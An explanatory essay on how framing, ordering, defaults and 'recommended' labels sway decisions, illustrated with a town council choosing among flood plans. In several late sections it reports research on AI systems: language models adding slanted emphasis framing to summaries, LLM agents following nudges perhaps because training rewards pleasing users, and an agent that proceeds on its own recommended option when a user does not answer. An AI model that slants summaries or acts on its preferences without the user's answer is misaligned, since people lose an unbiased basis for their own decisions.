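People can also misjudge savings when a ratio is inverted, as Richard Larrick and Jack Soll showed with fuel economy in 2008. In one example, a town can replace either its 15-mile-per-gallon cars with 19-mile-per-gallon ones, or its 34-mile-per-gallon cars with 44-mile-per-gallon ones. Over 10,000 miles, the first change saves 140 gallons per car and the second saves 67, although the second looks bigger. When people saw miles per gallon, 25% chose the change that saved more fuel, compared with 64% when they saw gallons per 100 miles. Fuel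 used per mile is easier to compare because equal differences mean equal savings over the same distance.

### Seeing a plan alone or beside another

Some figures are hard to judge without something to compare them with. Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that this difficulty can reverse people's preferences. He asked how much people would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, showing some people both and others only one.

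| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |

When people saw both dictionaries together, they valued the larger one, which had a torn cover, at $8 more than the smaller one. When each person saw only one, the smaller dictionary was valued at $4 more. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. The number of entries therefore mattered more when people could compare the two.

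Hsee argues that the reversal occurs because people give more weight to a hard-to-judge attribute when they see the options together. Leong and colleagues describe a later experiment by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie that supports a slightly different account. People who had seen one or both options estimated the average and range of the hard-to-judge attribute. Giving these estimates to people who saw only one option was enough to reproduce the reversal. The second option apparently matters because it shows people what values to expect, and a presenter could provide that information even when showing a single plan.

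Suppose again that C's floodwall cuts through the cemetery. A member who sees only C can tell at once that this is bad, but she may not know whether 900 is a good number of homes to protect. If she sees C beside B, the 200 extra homes will probably count for more.

The side-by-side judgement isn't necessarily better. The town will live with only one plan, so small differences in how two walls look may matter much less once one is built. But 200 flooded homes are a serious loss whether or not anyone remembers the other plan. For outcomes like flooding, the council should therefore see the plans together or at least know the range.

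### When a language model writes the description

Language models now write many of the summaries that people read before making a decision. They often influence those decisions through *emphasis framing*, which means drawing attention to some true facts instead of others. For example, one summary of C might begin with the 900 homes and another with the cemetery. These summaries are not equivalent, so people who respond differently to them are not necessarily making a mistake.

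*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured this kind of framing in news summaries by 27 models. The models' summaries often contained more framing than those written by people, and the rates were especially high for science and public health. But the amount varied widely with the topic and how a model had been trained. The study measured only the texts, so it doesn't show how much they would change people's decisions.

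*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) provides some evidence for that next step. It cites research in which altered headlines influenced group decisions, and another study in which experts accepted language models' suggestions with little revision. It is therefore risky to let a model summarize each flood plan separately. The model might describe B by the homes it protects and C by the homes it leaves exposed, and a council member who reads only the summaries would have no way to notice.

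Summaries can also differ in how much detail they keep. A *gist* summary gives the basic meaning, such as "C protects more homes but takes longer", while a *verbatim* summary keeps the literal details. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) compared the two kinds, using an AI assistant that summarized participants' own notes. Participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time, giving up a few points for each fact, and then chose an option. The details kept in the verbatim summaries were mostly descriptions rather than exact figures.

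In the main study, 54 people chose more accurately with either kind of summary than with no assistant. Accuracy did not differ overall between gist and verbatim summaries, but it was higher with gist when the important facts came in random order. People also felt more confident in the information with gist. The sample was small, and Quan and Chin's preliminary study, also with 54 people, found no significant difference in accuracy between the two formats. The assistant also prompted people to think about their priorities, which may explain some of the improvement over having no assistant.

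A gist summary can leave out the amounts people need to compare tradeoffs. According to *fuzzy-trace theory*, which Quan and Chin build on, people often simplify numbers into categories such as "some" and "none". Kühberger explains how this could produce the original framing effect. "Some people will be saved" sounds better than "some or none will be saved", while "some will die" sounds worse than "some or none will die". A gist summary of the flood plans could encourage the same shortcut, because "D leaves no homes exposed, but C leaves some" omits both the number of homes and the 30 million it would cost to protect them. The gist can still help people navigate a long report, as long as the figures are beside it.

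### Fairer descriptions

The simplest precaution is to give both sides of each outcome, as in "B protects 700 of the 1,000 homes and leaves 300 exposed." DeKay's results suggest that complete descriptions help. A ten-point gap remained in his study because one group read about people "saved" and "not saved" while the other read about people who "die" and "do not die". A presenter can avoid this difference by using the same positive and negative words for everyone. Kühberger describes a version of the disease problem in which James Druckman told people that 200 would be saved and 400 would die, and they no longer favoured either programme.

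However, giving both sides isn't perfectly neutral. Leong and colleagues cite evidence that people rate options relatively favourably when they read both sides, so a presenter that described only B this way might give it an advantage.

A fixed template avoids that problem by using the same attributes, units and sentence structure for every plan. If a language model writes the descriptions, it can fill in the figures and add anything unusual, such as the cemetery, in a separate field that every plan has. The council should approve the template before it sees the plans, because reporting cost per home instead of homes protected could decide the vote.

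The template should also use one denominator throughout, such as homes out of 1,000. This prevents mistakes like those with the cancer rates, but it doesn't remove framing effects. In *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, people chose between two drugs after reading how often scientific findings had replicated. When the replication rate was given as 43%, one of the drugs was chosen by 80% of people who read a positive description and 43% of those who read a negative one. When the rate was given as "2 of 5", the gap was nearly the same, at 81% and 46%.

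Finally, the presenter should show how uncertain each figure is. If engineers expect B to protect between 650 and 750 homes, printing the range prevents members from reading 700 as a minimum. This need not hurt the engineers' credibility much, since Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that numerical ranges reduced people's trust in figures only slightly. But separate ranges can hide a consistent difference between two plans. If B protects 600 to 800 homes and C protects 750 to 950, the ranges overlap, but if both depend on the same rainfall forecast, C may protect more homes than B under every forecast. The council therefore also needs a range for the difference in homes protected.

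## Order in lists and position on the screen

Even if every plan has an equally fair description, one has to come first. A council member who studies all the plans carefully and attaches no meaning to their positions should choose the same plan whatever the order. Most people read less carefully, and different reading habits favour different positions.

| What the reader does | Positions that gain |
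|---|---|
| Reads everything, then compares | None |
| Stops at the first acceptable plan | The first, then a gradual decline |
| Gets tired while looking for reasons to approve | Early ones |
| Gets tired while looking for reasons to reject | Late ones |
| Skims because of interruptions | The first, the second and possibly the last |
| Compares each new plan with her current favourite | The first or the last, depending on the length of the list |
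| Chooses later, from memory | The first and the last |
| Assumes that the presenter put the best plan first | The first |
| Looks mainly at the centre of the screen | The middle |

Most of these possibilities come from *It's Good to Be First*, by Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues. The two rows about tiredness differ because a tired reader finds less of whatever she is looking for, so if she is looking for faults, the later plans seem to have fewer of them.

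### Lists in random order

The best items on a list are often already at the top, so their popularity isn't evidence that position matters. Researchers separate the effects of position and quality by looking for lists whose order is unrelated to quality.

Feenberg and colleagues studied a weekly email in which the US National Bureau of Economic Research announces about 20 new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. At the time, the order depended on when staff finished processing each paper, which was unrelated to signs of quality such as a highly cited author. The first paper listed got about 33% more views, 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. The last also got about 10% more views and 17% more downloads, but no clear increase in citations. Feenberg and colleagues think that many subscribers skim, because a gradual loss of interest can't explain both the jump at the top and the recovery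 at the bottom. The bias was only slightly smaller among subscribers with university addresses, who presumably had a professional interest in the papers. The bureau now randomizes the order.

Being listed first on a ballot can gain a candidate votes. California officials randomly order the alphabet to set the order of candidates, then rotate that order through 80 districts for statewide offices. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, analysed 473 candidates from 1978 to 2002. Being listed first had no detectable effect on major-party candidates in general elections, but it added one to three percentage points to their vote in primaries. It might have changed the winner in up to 12% of primary races.

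Some published estimates are much larger. The Center for Civic Design (2025), in a guide to randomizing ballots, cites a ten-point advantage for George W. Bush in 2000 where he was listed first instead of last. Ho and Imai doubt estimates like this because California makes only one draw per election, so differences between districts can be mistaken for effects of order. Testing many candidates separately also produces some large differences by chance.

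Ho and Imai explain their own results by the effort of reading. A voter reads about the next candidate only if

$$p\,\Delta > c,$$

where $\Delta$ is what she expects to gain by finding someone better, $p$ is the chance that her vote decides the election and $c$ is the effort. Party labels reduce the need to read further in a general election, but they don't help in a primary, where all the candidates have the same one. This model rules out any advantage for the middle or the end of the ballot. It also suggests that order should matter less to a council of eleven than to a state's voters, because each member's vote is far more likely to be decisive.

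The benefit of being listed first also varies by candidate. In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) analyzed 29,076 local elections in California, which have no party labels. Being listed first raised a non-white woman's chance of winning by almost nine percentage points, but a white man's by just under 2.5. Their explanation is that first place helps most when voters would otherwise have overlooked the candidate.

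### Looking and liking

In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 searches on the travel site Expedia, about a third of which showed hotels in random order. In the randomly ordered searches, shoppers were 6.2 percentage points more likely to click on a hotel in the top five places than on one in place 21 or below. But once a shopper had clicked on a hotel, its place made practically no difference to whether she booked it. The estimated difference was 0.01 percentage points, give or take about half a point.

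Under Expedia's normal ranking, hotels near the top also got more bookings per click because Expedia had put more attractive hotels there. Anyone who had only those data might wrongly conclude that a high position makes a hotel more attractive.

Shoppers might still click near the top because they expect better hotels there. Ursu tested this using adverts for unnamed discount hotels, which Expedia often inserted at fixed places in the list. An advert pushes the next hotel down the screen without changing its rank among the hotels. Shoppers clicked less on hotels pushed down this way, which suggests that the effort of reaching them matters, although an advert could also distract people. Ursu used a model to estimate the average cost of moving one place down at $2.64, and at $1.92 in the later journal version of *The Power of Rankings*.

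The *examination model* describes this pattern by separating looking from liking:

$$P(\text{click on plan } i \text{ at rank } k) = e_k \, a_i.$$

Here $e_k$ is the probability that a person looks at rank $k$, and $a_i$ is the probability that she likes plan $i$ enough to click on it once she has looked.

Suppose the town lists three flood plans on its website, cheapest first, and residents can click on any of them to read more. Of 1,000 visitors, 900 look at the first plan, 600 at the second and 400 at the third.

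| Plan | Rank | Share who look | Share of those who like it | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 90% | 40% | 360 |
| B | 2 | 60% | 50% | 300 |
| C | 3 | 40% | 60% | 240 |

Ranking the plans by clicks reverses the order of people's preferences. Plan F gets the most clicks because it is the cheapest and is therefore listed first, but it is the plan people like least when they look at it.

The town can correct this by rotating the order. It shows 1,000 visitors each of the orders F-B-C, B-C-F and C-F-B, so each plan appears equally often at each rank. F then gets 760 clicks, B gets 950 and C gets 1,140, which matches their true appeal of 4 to 5 to 6. Across the three orders, first place gets 1,350 clicks, second place 900 and third place 600, so second place gets two-thirds as many looks as first, and third place gets four-ninths as many. The town can then correct its original figures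 by dividing 360, 300 and 240 by 1, 2/3 and 4/9. This gives 360, 450 and 540, the number of clicks each plan would have got in first place.

The model also helps explain which plans gain most from a better position. Moving a plan from rank $k$ up to rank $j$ adds $(e_j - e_k)\,a_i$ to its chance of a click, so a plan that people like more gains more. Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, found this pattern in the Expedia data. Moving an average hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its clicks by about 40% and its bookings by about 38%, and cheaper and better-liked hotels gained most. On ballots, by contrast, the candidates who gain most seem to be the ones voters know least about. This fits the model if voters consider a famous candidate wherever her name appears, because a higher place then does little to increase her chance of being considered. The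 plan that gains most from first place would therefore be one that members would like but might otherwise miss.

The simple version assumes that whether people look at a plan depends only on its rank, which is wrong if they stop once they find something acceptable. Suppose each resident can support only one plan, reads from the top and picks the first she likes. If her opinions of the three plans are independent, F gets 40% of the support, B 30% and C 18%, and the other 12% support nothing. In the reverse order, C gets 60%, B 20% and F 8%. How many people look at the second plan depends on how good the first one is. Feenberg and colleagues found a hint of this, since the second paper got fewer downloads when the first had a star author, but that happened in only five weeks. If readers behave this way, the town can still rotate the order, but it can't correct the results with one fixed set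 of looking rates.

### Plans presented one after another

A council may also hear its engineers present the plans in turn, so that everyone hears all of them. The closest experiment is in *Order in Choice*, by Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, where 142 people tasted two to five samples of wine and named their favourite. The researchers gave each person the same wine every time without telling them. About 70% of people who tasted two samples preferred the first. With four or five samples, the last also had an advantage, but only among people who knew a lot about wine.

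Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that people compare each new wine with their current favourite, and that the favourite wins 70% of the time. With $n$ wines, the first must win $n-1$ comparisons to be the final choice, so its chance is $0.7^{\,n-1}$. A later wine in position $k$ must beat the current favourite and then win the remaining $n-k$ comparisons, so its chance is $0.3 \times 0.7^{\,n-k}$.

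| Wines tasted | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | | | |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% | | |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% | |
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

A single habit can therefore help both the first and last wines in a sequence. The first wine has the advantage of starting as the favourite, but it has more chances to lose in a longer sequence. The second is in the worst position in every sequence of three or more. Mantonakis and colleagues fit the data more closely by assuming that later favourites are harder to beat, but the subgroups of 13 to 24 people were too small to test such details. They think people who knew less about wine compared the samples less persistently, which would explain why the last one had no advantage with them.

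Studies of real tastings give mixed results. Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues (2018) examined records of 136 whisky tastings with seven whiskies each and found that people rated the last one highest and were more likely to vote it their favourite. The tastings weren't a randomized trial, so the whiskies served last may have differed from the rest. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that expert judges in a television baking competition favoured the first dish in blind tastings. Expertise evidently doesn't remove the effect of order, but a presenter can't reliably predict from these studies whether the first or the last option will benefit. It is safer to let members go back to the written plans before they vote.

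### Plans side by side

A comparison table leaves the decision-maker less to remember, but each plan still has a position in it. If each plan is a row, as in the flood table, the plans form a list with a top and a bottom. If each plan is a column, the table has room for many attributes but fewer plans, and one plan may be in the middle.

Being in the middle of the screen may also help an option. In eye-tracking research published in 2012, Selin Atalay and colleagues found that people looked more at products in the horizontal centre of a display and were more likely to choose them. In a table of plans A, C and D sorted by cost, C is both the central column and the moderate plan, so it could gain from its position and from the compromise effect. Reordering the columns to C, A, D would move C out of the centre without changing its moderate figures, so a presenter can shuffle the columns to find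 out how much of C's support comes from its position.

Whether the plans are in rows or columns, each attribute should be in the same place for every plan. The order of the attributes may also matter. Members who read only part of the flood table will probably read the cost, because it is the first column of figures, and this would favour A.

Small screens make this worse. In Greminger's model, a shopper can't consider a hotel until she has scrolled to it. On a phone, a table with plans as columns may hide the third plan, and a table with plans as rows may hide the last attribute. If that attribute is "years to finish", hiding it would help D. A presenter should check the table on the smallest screen that members use.

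### Should the likeliest plan come first?

Designers are often told to put the best guess at the top. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, summarize Apple's 2019 guidelines for machine learning, which advise listing the most likely option first, selecting it in advance where it makes sense, and using the order to indicate how confident the system is. When a list follows this advice, people who assume that the first option is best are reading it as its designer intended, and a "recommended" label would reinforce that assumption.

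Putting the system's top-rated options first works well when the options are guesses at one right answer and the system guesses well. It can also help when people broadly agree about what is good. Ursu simulated a ranking based on shoppers' estimated preferences and found that it almost doubled their benefit compared with Expedia's own ranking, with at least 40% of the gain coming from easier searching. Greminger simulated separate rankings to maximise revenue, bookings and shoppers' benefit. All three did better than random order on all three measures, so even the revenue ranking helped shoppers. Earlier analyses of the same data found sharper conflicts between these aims, and nobody tested these rankings on actual shoppers.

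Flood plans are a harder case, because members with different priorities have different best plans. The list is also short, so a good order saves less effort. On the town's website, the best order, C-B-F, would produce 1,000 clicks per 1,000 visitors. Random order would produce 950 on average, and the cheapest-first order produces 900. But C's clicks would vary from 240 to 540 depending on its position. With three plans, the presenter's choice of order therefore has little effect on whether people find plans they like, but a large effect on which plan gets their attention. With 500 plans, order matters more for finding good plans, because nobody will reach the end of the list and a random order would put most of the good ones too far down to be seen.

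A system that learns from people's choices can also count the effect of its own list order as their preference. Apple's guidelines recommend learning from selections so that the most likely option comes first more often. On the town's website, such a system would keep F at the top because it gets the most clicks, and F would go on getting the most clicks there. The guidelines do warn that people's behaviour reflects what an app lets them see. Rotating the order for some visitors would provide the data needed to correct for this.

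### Random order, stated rules and sorting by the user

Random order prevents a presenter from deliberately favouring a plan, but it doesn't always remove the advantage of coming first. If 12 council members see three plans, the presenter can give each of the three rotated orders to four members. This spreads the advantage evenly across the plans, although each member may still lean towards the one she saw first. When a single minister decides, or everybody sees the same random order, one plan gets the whole advantage by chance. In California's local elections, for example, candidates are listed in a randomly drawn order, but first place still affects who wins.

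Rotation also keeps the same options next to each other, so B comes right after F in two of the three orders above and never right after C. Using all six possible orders would avoid this. Full randomization still has limits when people rank the options instead of picking one. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* found that some voters rank in patterns that depend on the ballot's layout, such as straight down the page, and that this could affect results even when the order is fully random.

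A stated rule, such as "cheapest first", lets everyone discuss the same table and see how much each increase in cost buys. It also lets members know that the first plan isn't necessarily the one the presenter prefers. But a neutral rule can still have unequal effects. Alphabetical order is as open as any rule, but California's Supreme Court ruled against it in 1975, partly because of research on the advantage of being listed first. The presenter would also have to choose the rule before seeing the plans. Otherwise, it could pick whichever rule puts its favourite at the top.

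Letting people sort the table gives them more control, but many won't use it. In data from a travel site similar to Expedia, Ursu found that people sorted or filtered the results in only 32% of searches, so the starting order still matters. *Optimizing Click-Through in Online Rankings with Endogenous Search Refinement*, a study of another hotel site, treats the options people consider as the result of both the site's ranking and their own sorting and filtering. A presenter could ask members to choose an order before it shows them any plans, so that nobody starts from the presenter's choice.

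Sorting by one attribute also puts extreme plans first. Sorting the six flood plans by cost or time puts A first, and sorting by homes puts D first. B and C never come first, although B is best at equal weights and C is best for a member who gives homes a weight of 0.6. A member has to sort by a score that combines the attributes to bring either plan to the top, and the software should let her set the weights.

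## Recommended labels, defaults and single plans put up for approval

A presenter can hint at a preference for B by moving it to the top of the list, or favour it openly in at least four ways.

| Device | In the flood example | If the council does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended label | The list says "B (Recommended)" | The town builds nothing |
| Pre-selected option | B's box is already ticked on the voting form | The town builds nothing, but a member who hands in the form unchanged votes for B |
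| Default | B goes ahead on 1 March unless the council votes for something else | The town builds B |
| Single plan | The chair asks, "Do you approve plan B?" | The town builds nothing |

Researchers often use "default" for both a pre-selected option and one that takes effect without any action. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, use it for a pre-selected option, while McKenzie (2021) defines a default as an option imposed on people unless they actively select a different one. The difference matters for a council because someone still has to submit a form with Plan B pre-ticked, but under a true default the council approves Plan B even if it never meets.

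*Designing plant-based defaults to maximize uptake while minimizing reactance* proposes an experiment to compare several versions of the same default. 3,750 US adults will imagine a catered event and choose between a tofu sandwich and a chicken one. In some groups the tofu sandwich will be pre-selected, and in another an opt-out box will already be ticked. According to the plan, nobody has yet compared such designs directly.

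### Why people accept defaults

Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three routes by which a default can influence a choice, using a framework by Isaac Dinner and others.

- *Implied advice*: people assume that whoever set the default thinks it is a good choice.
- *Saved effort*: keeping the default takes less work than examining the other options and switching.
- *A shifted reference point*: people treat the default as something they already have and judge the other options as gains and losses from it.

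The flood plans show how strong the third route could be. For the member who gives homes a weight of 0.6, moving from B to C gains 0.20 on homes and loses 0.13 on cost and time together, so C is better by 0.07. Suppose she counts losses 2.25 times as much as gains, the figure from prospect theory. If B is the default, the 0.13 loss from switching counts as 0.29, which outweighs the 0.20 gain, so she keeps B. If C is the default, switching to B loses 0.20 on homes, which counts as 0.45, and gains only 0.13, so she keeps C. The default determines which plan she approves, even though her priorities are the same in both cases.

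The first route applies fully to a recommended label, which states the advice that a default only implies. The label also saves some effort, since a member can stop reading once she knows which plan the engineers favour, but she still has to pick one. It normally wouldn't shift the reference point, because people don't think of a recommended plan as one the town already has. Different wording could shift it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which arbitrarily calling a policy the "status quo" made it more attractive, so "current plan" may be a stronger label than "recommended".

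Following implied advice can be sensible, since the engineers know more about floodwalls than the council does. People also seem to consider who is advising them. In a study by David Tannenbaum and colleagues, defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever set them.

### How much defaults change choices

The most famous evidence on defaults comes from a 2003 paper on organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. In countries where people are donors unless they object, the share of donors was mostly in the high nineties in percentage terms, while in countries where people have to sign up it was far lower. This comparison exaggerates how much defaults change what people decide, because someone who has never thought about donation counts as a donor in the first group and a non-donor in the second. The countries also differ in other ways.

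Johnson and Goldstein's experiment avoids the second problem. They asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and to accept or change their donor status. Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us* reports that 82% were donors when donating was the default and 42% when it wasn't. The choice was hypothetical, but everyone was asked to think about it.

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 results from 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices. But the results varied widely. Defaults clearly increased uptake in 46 of the 58, had no clear effect in ten and reduced it in two. They worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices.

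To find out which routes mattered, two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design was likely to involve each one. Effects were larger in studies with more implied advice or a stronger shift in the reference point, while saved effort made no detectable difference. This gives some reason to think a label would keep a good part of a default's power, but the evidence is weak because the raters were guessing at what went on in participants' minds. The studies also hardly varied the effort of switching, which governments do vary. Chile, for example, went from letting people opt out of organ donation with a tick to requiring a notarized statement.

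Researchers disagree more broadly about whether published studies exaggerate the effects of *nudges*, which are changes in presentation that steer people without removing any options. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, including defaults, and estimated an average effect of about 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a different correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. They estimated an average effect of 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. They noted that effects varied a lot, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does very little.

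Jachimowicz and colleagues had found no such problem with defaults. Their correction suggested that studies with *large* effects were missing, and adding them raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. However, such corrections assume that results are symmetrical around the average, and they are unreliable when true effects differ as much as these do. Defaults can very likely have large effects, but 27 points is a poor prediction for any particular vote.

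Time to think may explain some of the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments and a meta-analysis that included four pilot studies. Defaults did more to increase choice of the desired option when people had to decide quickly, and had little or no advantage when people had more time. A council that has had the plans for a month may therefore be less susceptible to a default than one that reads them at the meeting.

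Presenters may understand defaults well enough to steer a decision with them. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research by Julian Zlatev and others in which people often misjudged the effect of a default. But McKenzie's experiments cast doubt on how common this is, and suggest that people can set defaults effectively when they want to influence somebody.

### Scoring defaults against an optimal chooser

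These studies show that people follow defaults, but not whether following them is a mistake. Frederick Callaway and colleagues designed a game that can measure this because every choice in it has a known value. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reports the human results and compares them with those of AI agents.

The player sees a table with a row for each kind of prize and a column for each basket. She knows how many points each prize is worth, but the number of each prize in each basket is hidden, and revealing one number costs her points. If $p_j$ is the value of prize $j$ and $b_{ij}$ is the number of those prizes in basket $i$, choosing basket $i$ after $k$ reveals at two points each earns

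$$\sum_j p_j\, b_{ij} - 2k.$$

This resembles choosing a plan from long reports. The prize values are like the member's weights, and each number takes some effort to find.

The default is the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what each prize is worth. Suppose there are two kinds of prize, worth 20 and 10 points to a player. Basket 1 contains six of the first and three of the second, for a total of 150 points. Basket 2 contains three and seven, for a total of 130. Basket 2 is the default because it has ten prizes instead of nine, but this player would do better with basket 1. If each prize were worth 15 points, basket 2 would be better. Making B the default for the whole council is similar, because B is the best plan at equal weights but not for a member who cares mostly about homes.

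People picked the default basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% for the same basket when no default was set, and their average earnings rose from 161 points to 175. Choosing at random earns 150 points and the best possible strategy for revealing and choosing earns about 184, so the default moved people from about a third of the way between the two to about three-quarters. Some players must have taken a default that was wrong for them, but defaults helped on average because whoever set them could see the hidden numbers.

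Suggestions had much less effect. In another version, the game recommended a random basket and revealed its highest number for free. When the suggestion came at the start, people chose that basket 35% of the time, compared with about 17% expected by chance among six baskets. When it came after they had chosen, 25% switched to the suggested basket. Average earnings hardly changed, at 171 points without a suggestion, 171 with an early one and 174 with a late one. A random suggestion can evidently attract people without lowering their earnings much, at least in a game where the other baskets are usually about as good.

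The game was also used to test an alternative to recommendations. Six numbers were visible at the start, three of them picked at random. People earned 163 points when the other three were also random, 170 when they were the three most extreme numbers, and 175 when a model of human search chose the three most useful ones. A presenter may therefore be able to help people choose well by deciding which facts they see first, while leaving the choice of plan to them.

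AI agents in the same game often followed defaults even more than people did. GPT-4o and several other older models took the default every time it was offered, although stronger reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5 didn't differ clearly from people. An earlier version of the work, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), suggests that part of the cause may be training that rewards models for pleasing users. A council member who asks an assistant to check the presenter's recommendation can't assume she is getting an independent opinion.

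### Recommendations and evidence from an AI system

In 2023, Tim Miller proposed that AI systems stop recommending an answer and instead give evidence for and against the options a person is considering. If a council member says she is leaning towards C, such a system would tell her that C protects 200 more homes than B but takes two years longer and cuts through the cemetery. She would still have to weigh these facts herself.

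Miller later helped test the idea in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), in which 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked without help, and others used a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time. The system either recommended an answer, with or without further information, or let people explore the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation.

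Benk and Miller analysed the answers with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people tell two cases apart from how readily they say yes. Let $H$ be the share of real themes that a person accepts and $F$ the share of false ones, and let $Z$ convert each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad \text{criterion} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)].$$

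Suppose one council member approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, while another approves 90% of good plans and 34% of bad ones. Both have a sensitivity of 1.7, but the first member's criterion is 0 and the second's is −0.43, because he needs less evidence to approve a plan.

The type of help had no significant overall effect on sensitivity or accuracy, but all three designs with a recommendation lowered the criterion.

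| Help from the AI system | Criterion, compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09, not significant |

Exploration tools did not undo the effect of a recommendation, and people given an explanation lowered their standard the most. A presenter therefore can't assume that a few paragraphs of reasoning under the label will make members more critical.

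The case for removing the recommendation is weaker than it may look from the table. The gap between recommendation only and exploration only is 0.10, and with standard errors of 0.06 it could easily be chance. People who only explored also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per judgement compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got a plain recommendation, and they weren't significantly more accurate.

It isn't clear that a lower criterion was bad, either. The baseline in Benk and Miller's statistical model was 1.16, which means people were very reluctant to accept a theme, and the recommendations moved them towards the neutral point. Whether that is harmful depends on whether wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. The shift would be a serious problem in criminal investigations, Benk and Miller's example, because accepting a false match can mean accusing an innocent person.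 But it might help a council that has rejected sound flood plans for ten years.

Benk and Miller also report that people's knowledge of the task predicted their sensitivity but not their criterion. They conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but to support this they would need to show that a recommendation shifted knowledgeable people's criterion as much as other people's.

### Asking for a written reason

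A presenter can keep the recommendation but require people to explain their decision. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec tested this in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) with 129 students in a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. The researchers designed four of these to be bad. For example, one cited an invented or misapplied theory with made-up references, and another recommended irrelevant data. All the students had to accept or reject each suggestion, but only half had to write a brief reason each time.

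| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% |
| Decision and written reason | 86% | 41% |

The students who had to give reasons accepted at least as many of the sound suggestions as the other students, so they had not just become more suspicious of everything. This is a much better result than a general fall in reliance on AI, although they still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions.

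Many of the reasons were superficial. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable" or "extra evidence always nice", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". Requiring written reasons may have worked partly by slowing students down. Among those who did not accept every suggestion, the median decision time was about five minutes with written reasons and two minutes without.

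Having people decide on each suggestion separately, without giving reasons, seemed to make little difference. In the group that did this, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% in a third group that could accept the whole batch at once.

A council that has to write down why it prefers B may notice that its only reason is the engineers' label. But the students' task had mistakes to find, and a plan can have none and still be wrong for the town. The suggestions in that task also weren't alternatives to each other. A better question for rival plans would be "Why B instead of C?", since "B protects 700 homes" is a reason to approve B but doesn't show that B is better than C.

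### The menus that AI agents show

AI agents already use recommended labels when they ask people to choose. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people can reach through apps such as Telegram and Slack. Its documentation page *Ask user* tells the agent to offer two to four options, put the one it recommends first and add "(Recommended)" to its name. The user can always type a different answer. The page also tells the agent to ask only about decisions that belong to the user, and not for permission to proceed with its own plan.

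Anthropic tells developers how to add a free-text "Other" choice to the menus that Claude shows. Claude can also attach a visual preview to each option when comparing layouts or colours would help.

The two systems handle unanswered questions differently. When Claude asks a question, the work stops until the application returns an answer, and it can wait indefinitely. OpenClaw waits 15 minutes unless the agent sets another limit, then tells the agent to continue with its best judgement. The agent will presumably choose the option it has already labelled as recommended, so that option becomes the default for anyone who is away from the screen. This is convenient for choosing a file name, but a flood plan should never go ahead just because the mayor didn't answer in time.

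Menus like OpenClaw's make it hard to isolate the label's effect. If 80% of users pick the recommended option, they may be following the label, choosing the first item or agreeing with a good suggestion. None of the experiments above separates these explanations in such a menu. The basket game came closest, but its suggestion also gave people a free piece of information.

A test of the "recommended" label would need to vary the label and the option's position separately. For the same question, each user would see the agent's preferred option either first or lower down, with or without the label. Comparing users who saw that option in the same position would isolate the label's effect. To find out whether people follow bad advice, the test would also have to put the label on weaker options in low-stakes choices and tell the users afterwards.

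### Approving or rejecting a single plan

Being able to reject a single plan gives a person only limited control over the outcome. On the scales used for the flood example, doing nothing is worth 0.11 to the member who gives homes a weight of 0.6, because it costs nothing and takes no time but protects no homes. Every plan is worth more to her than that, so she would approve any of them if it were presented alone, even F. A presenter that chooses which plan goes to a vote can therefore get its own favourite approved, as long as most members prefer it to doing nothing.

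Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, such as running a command.

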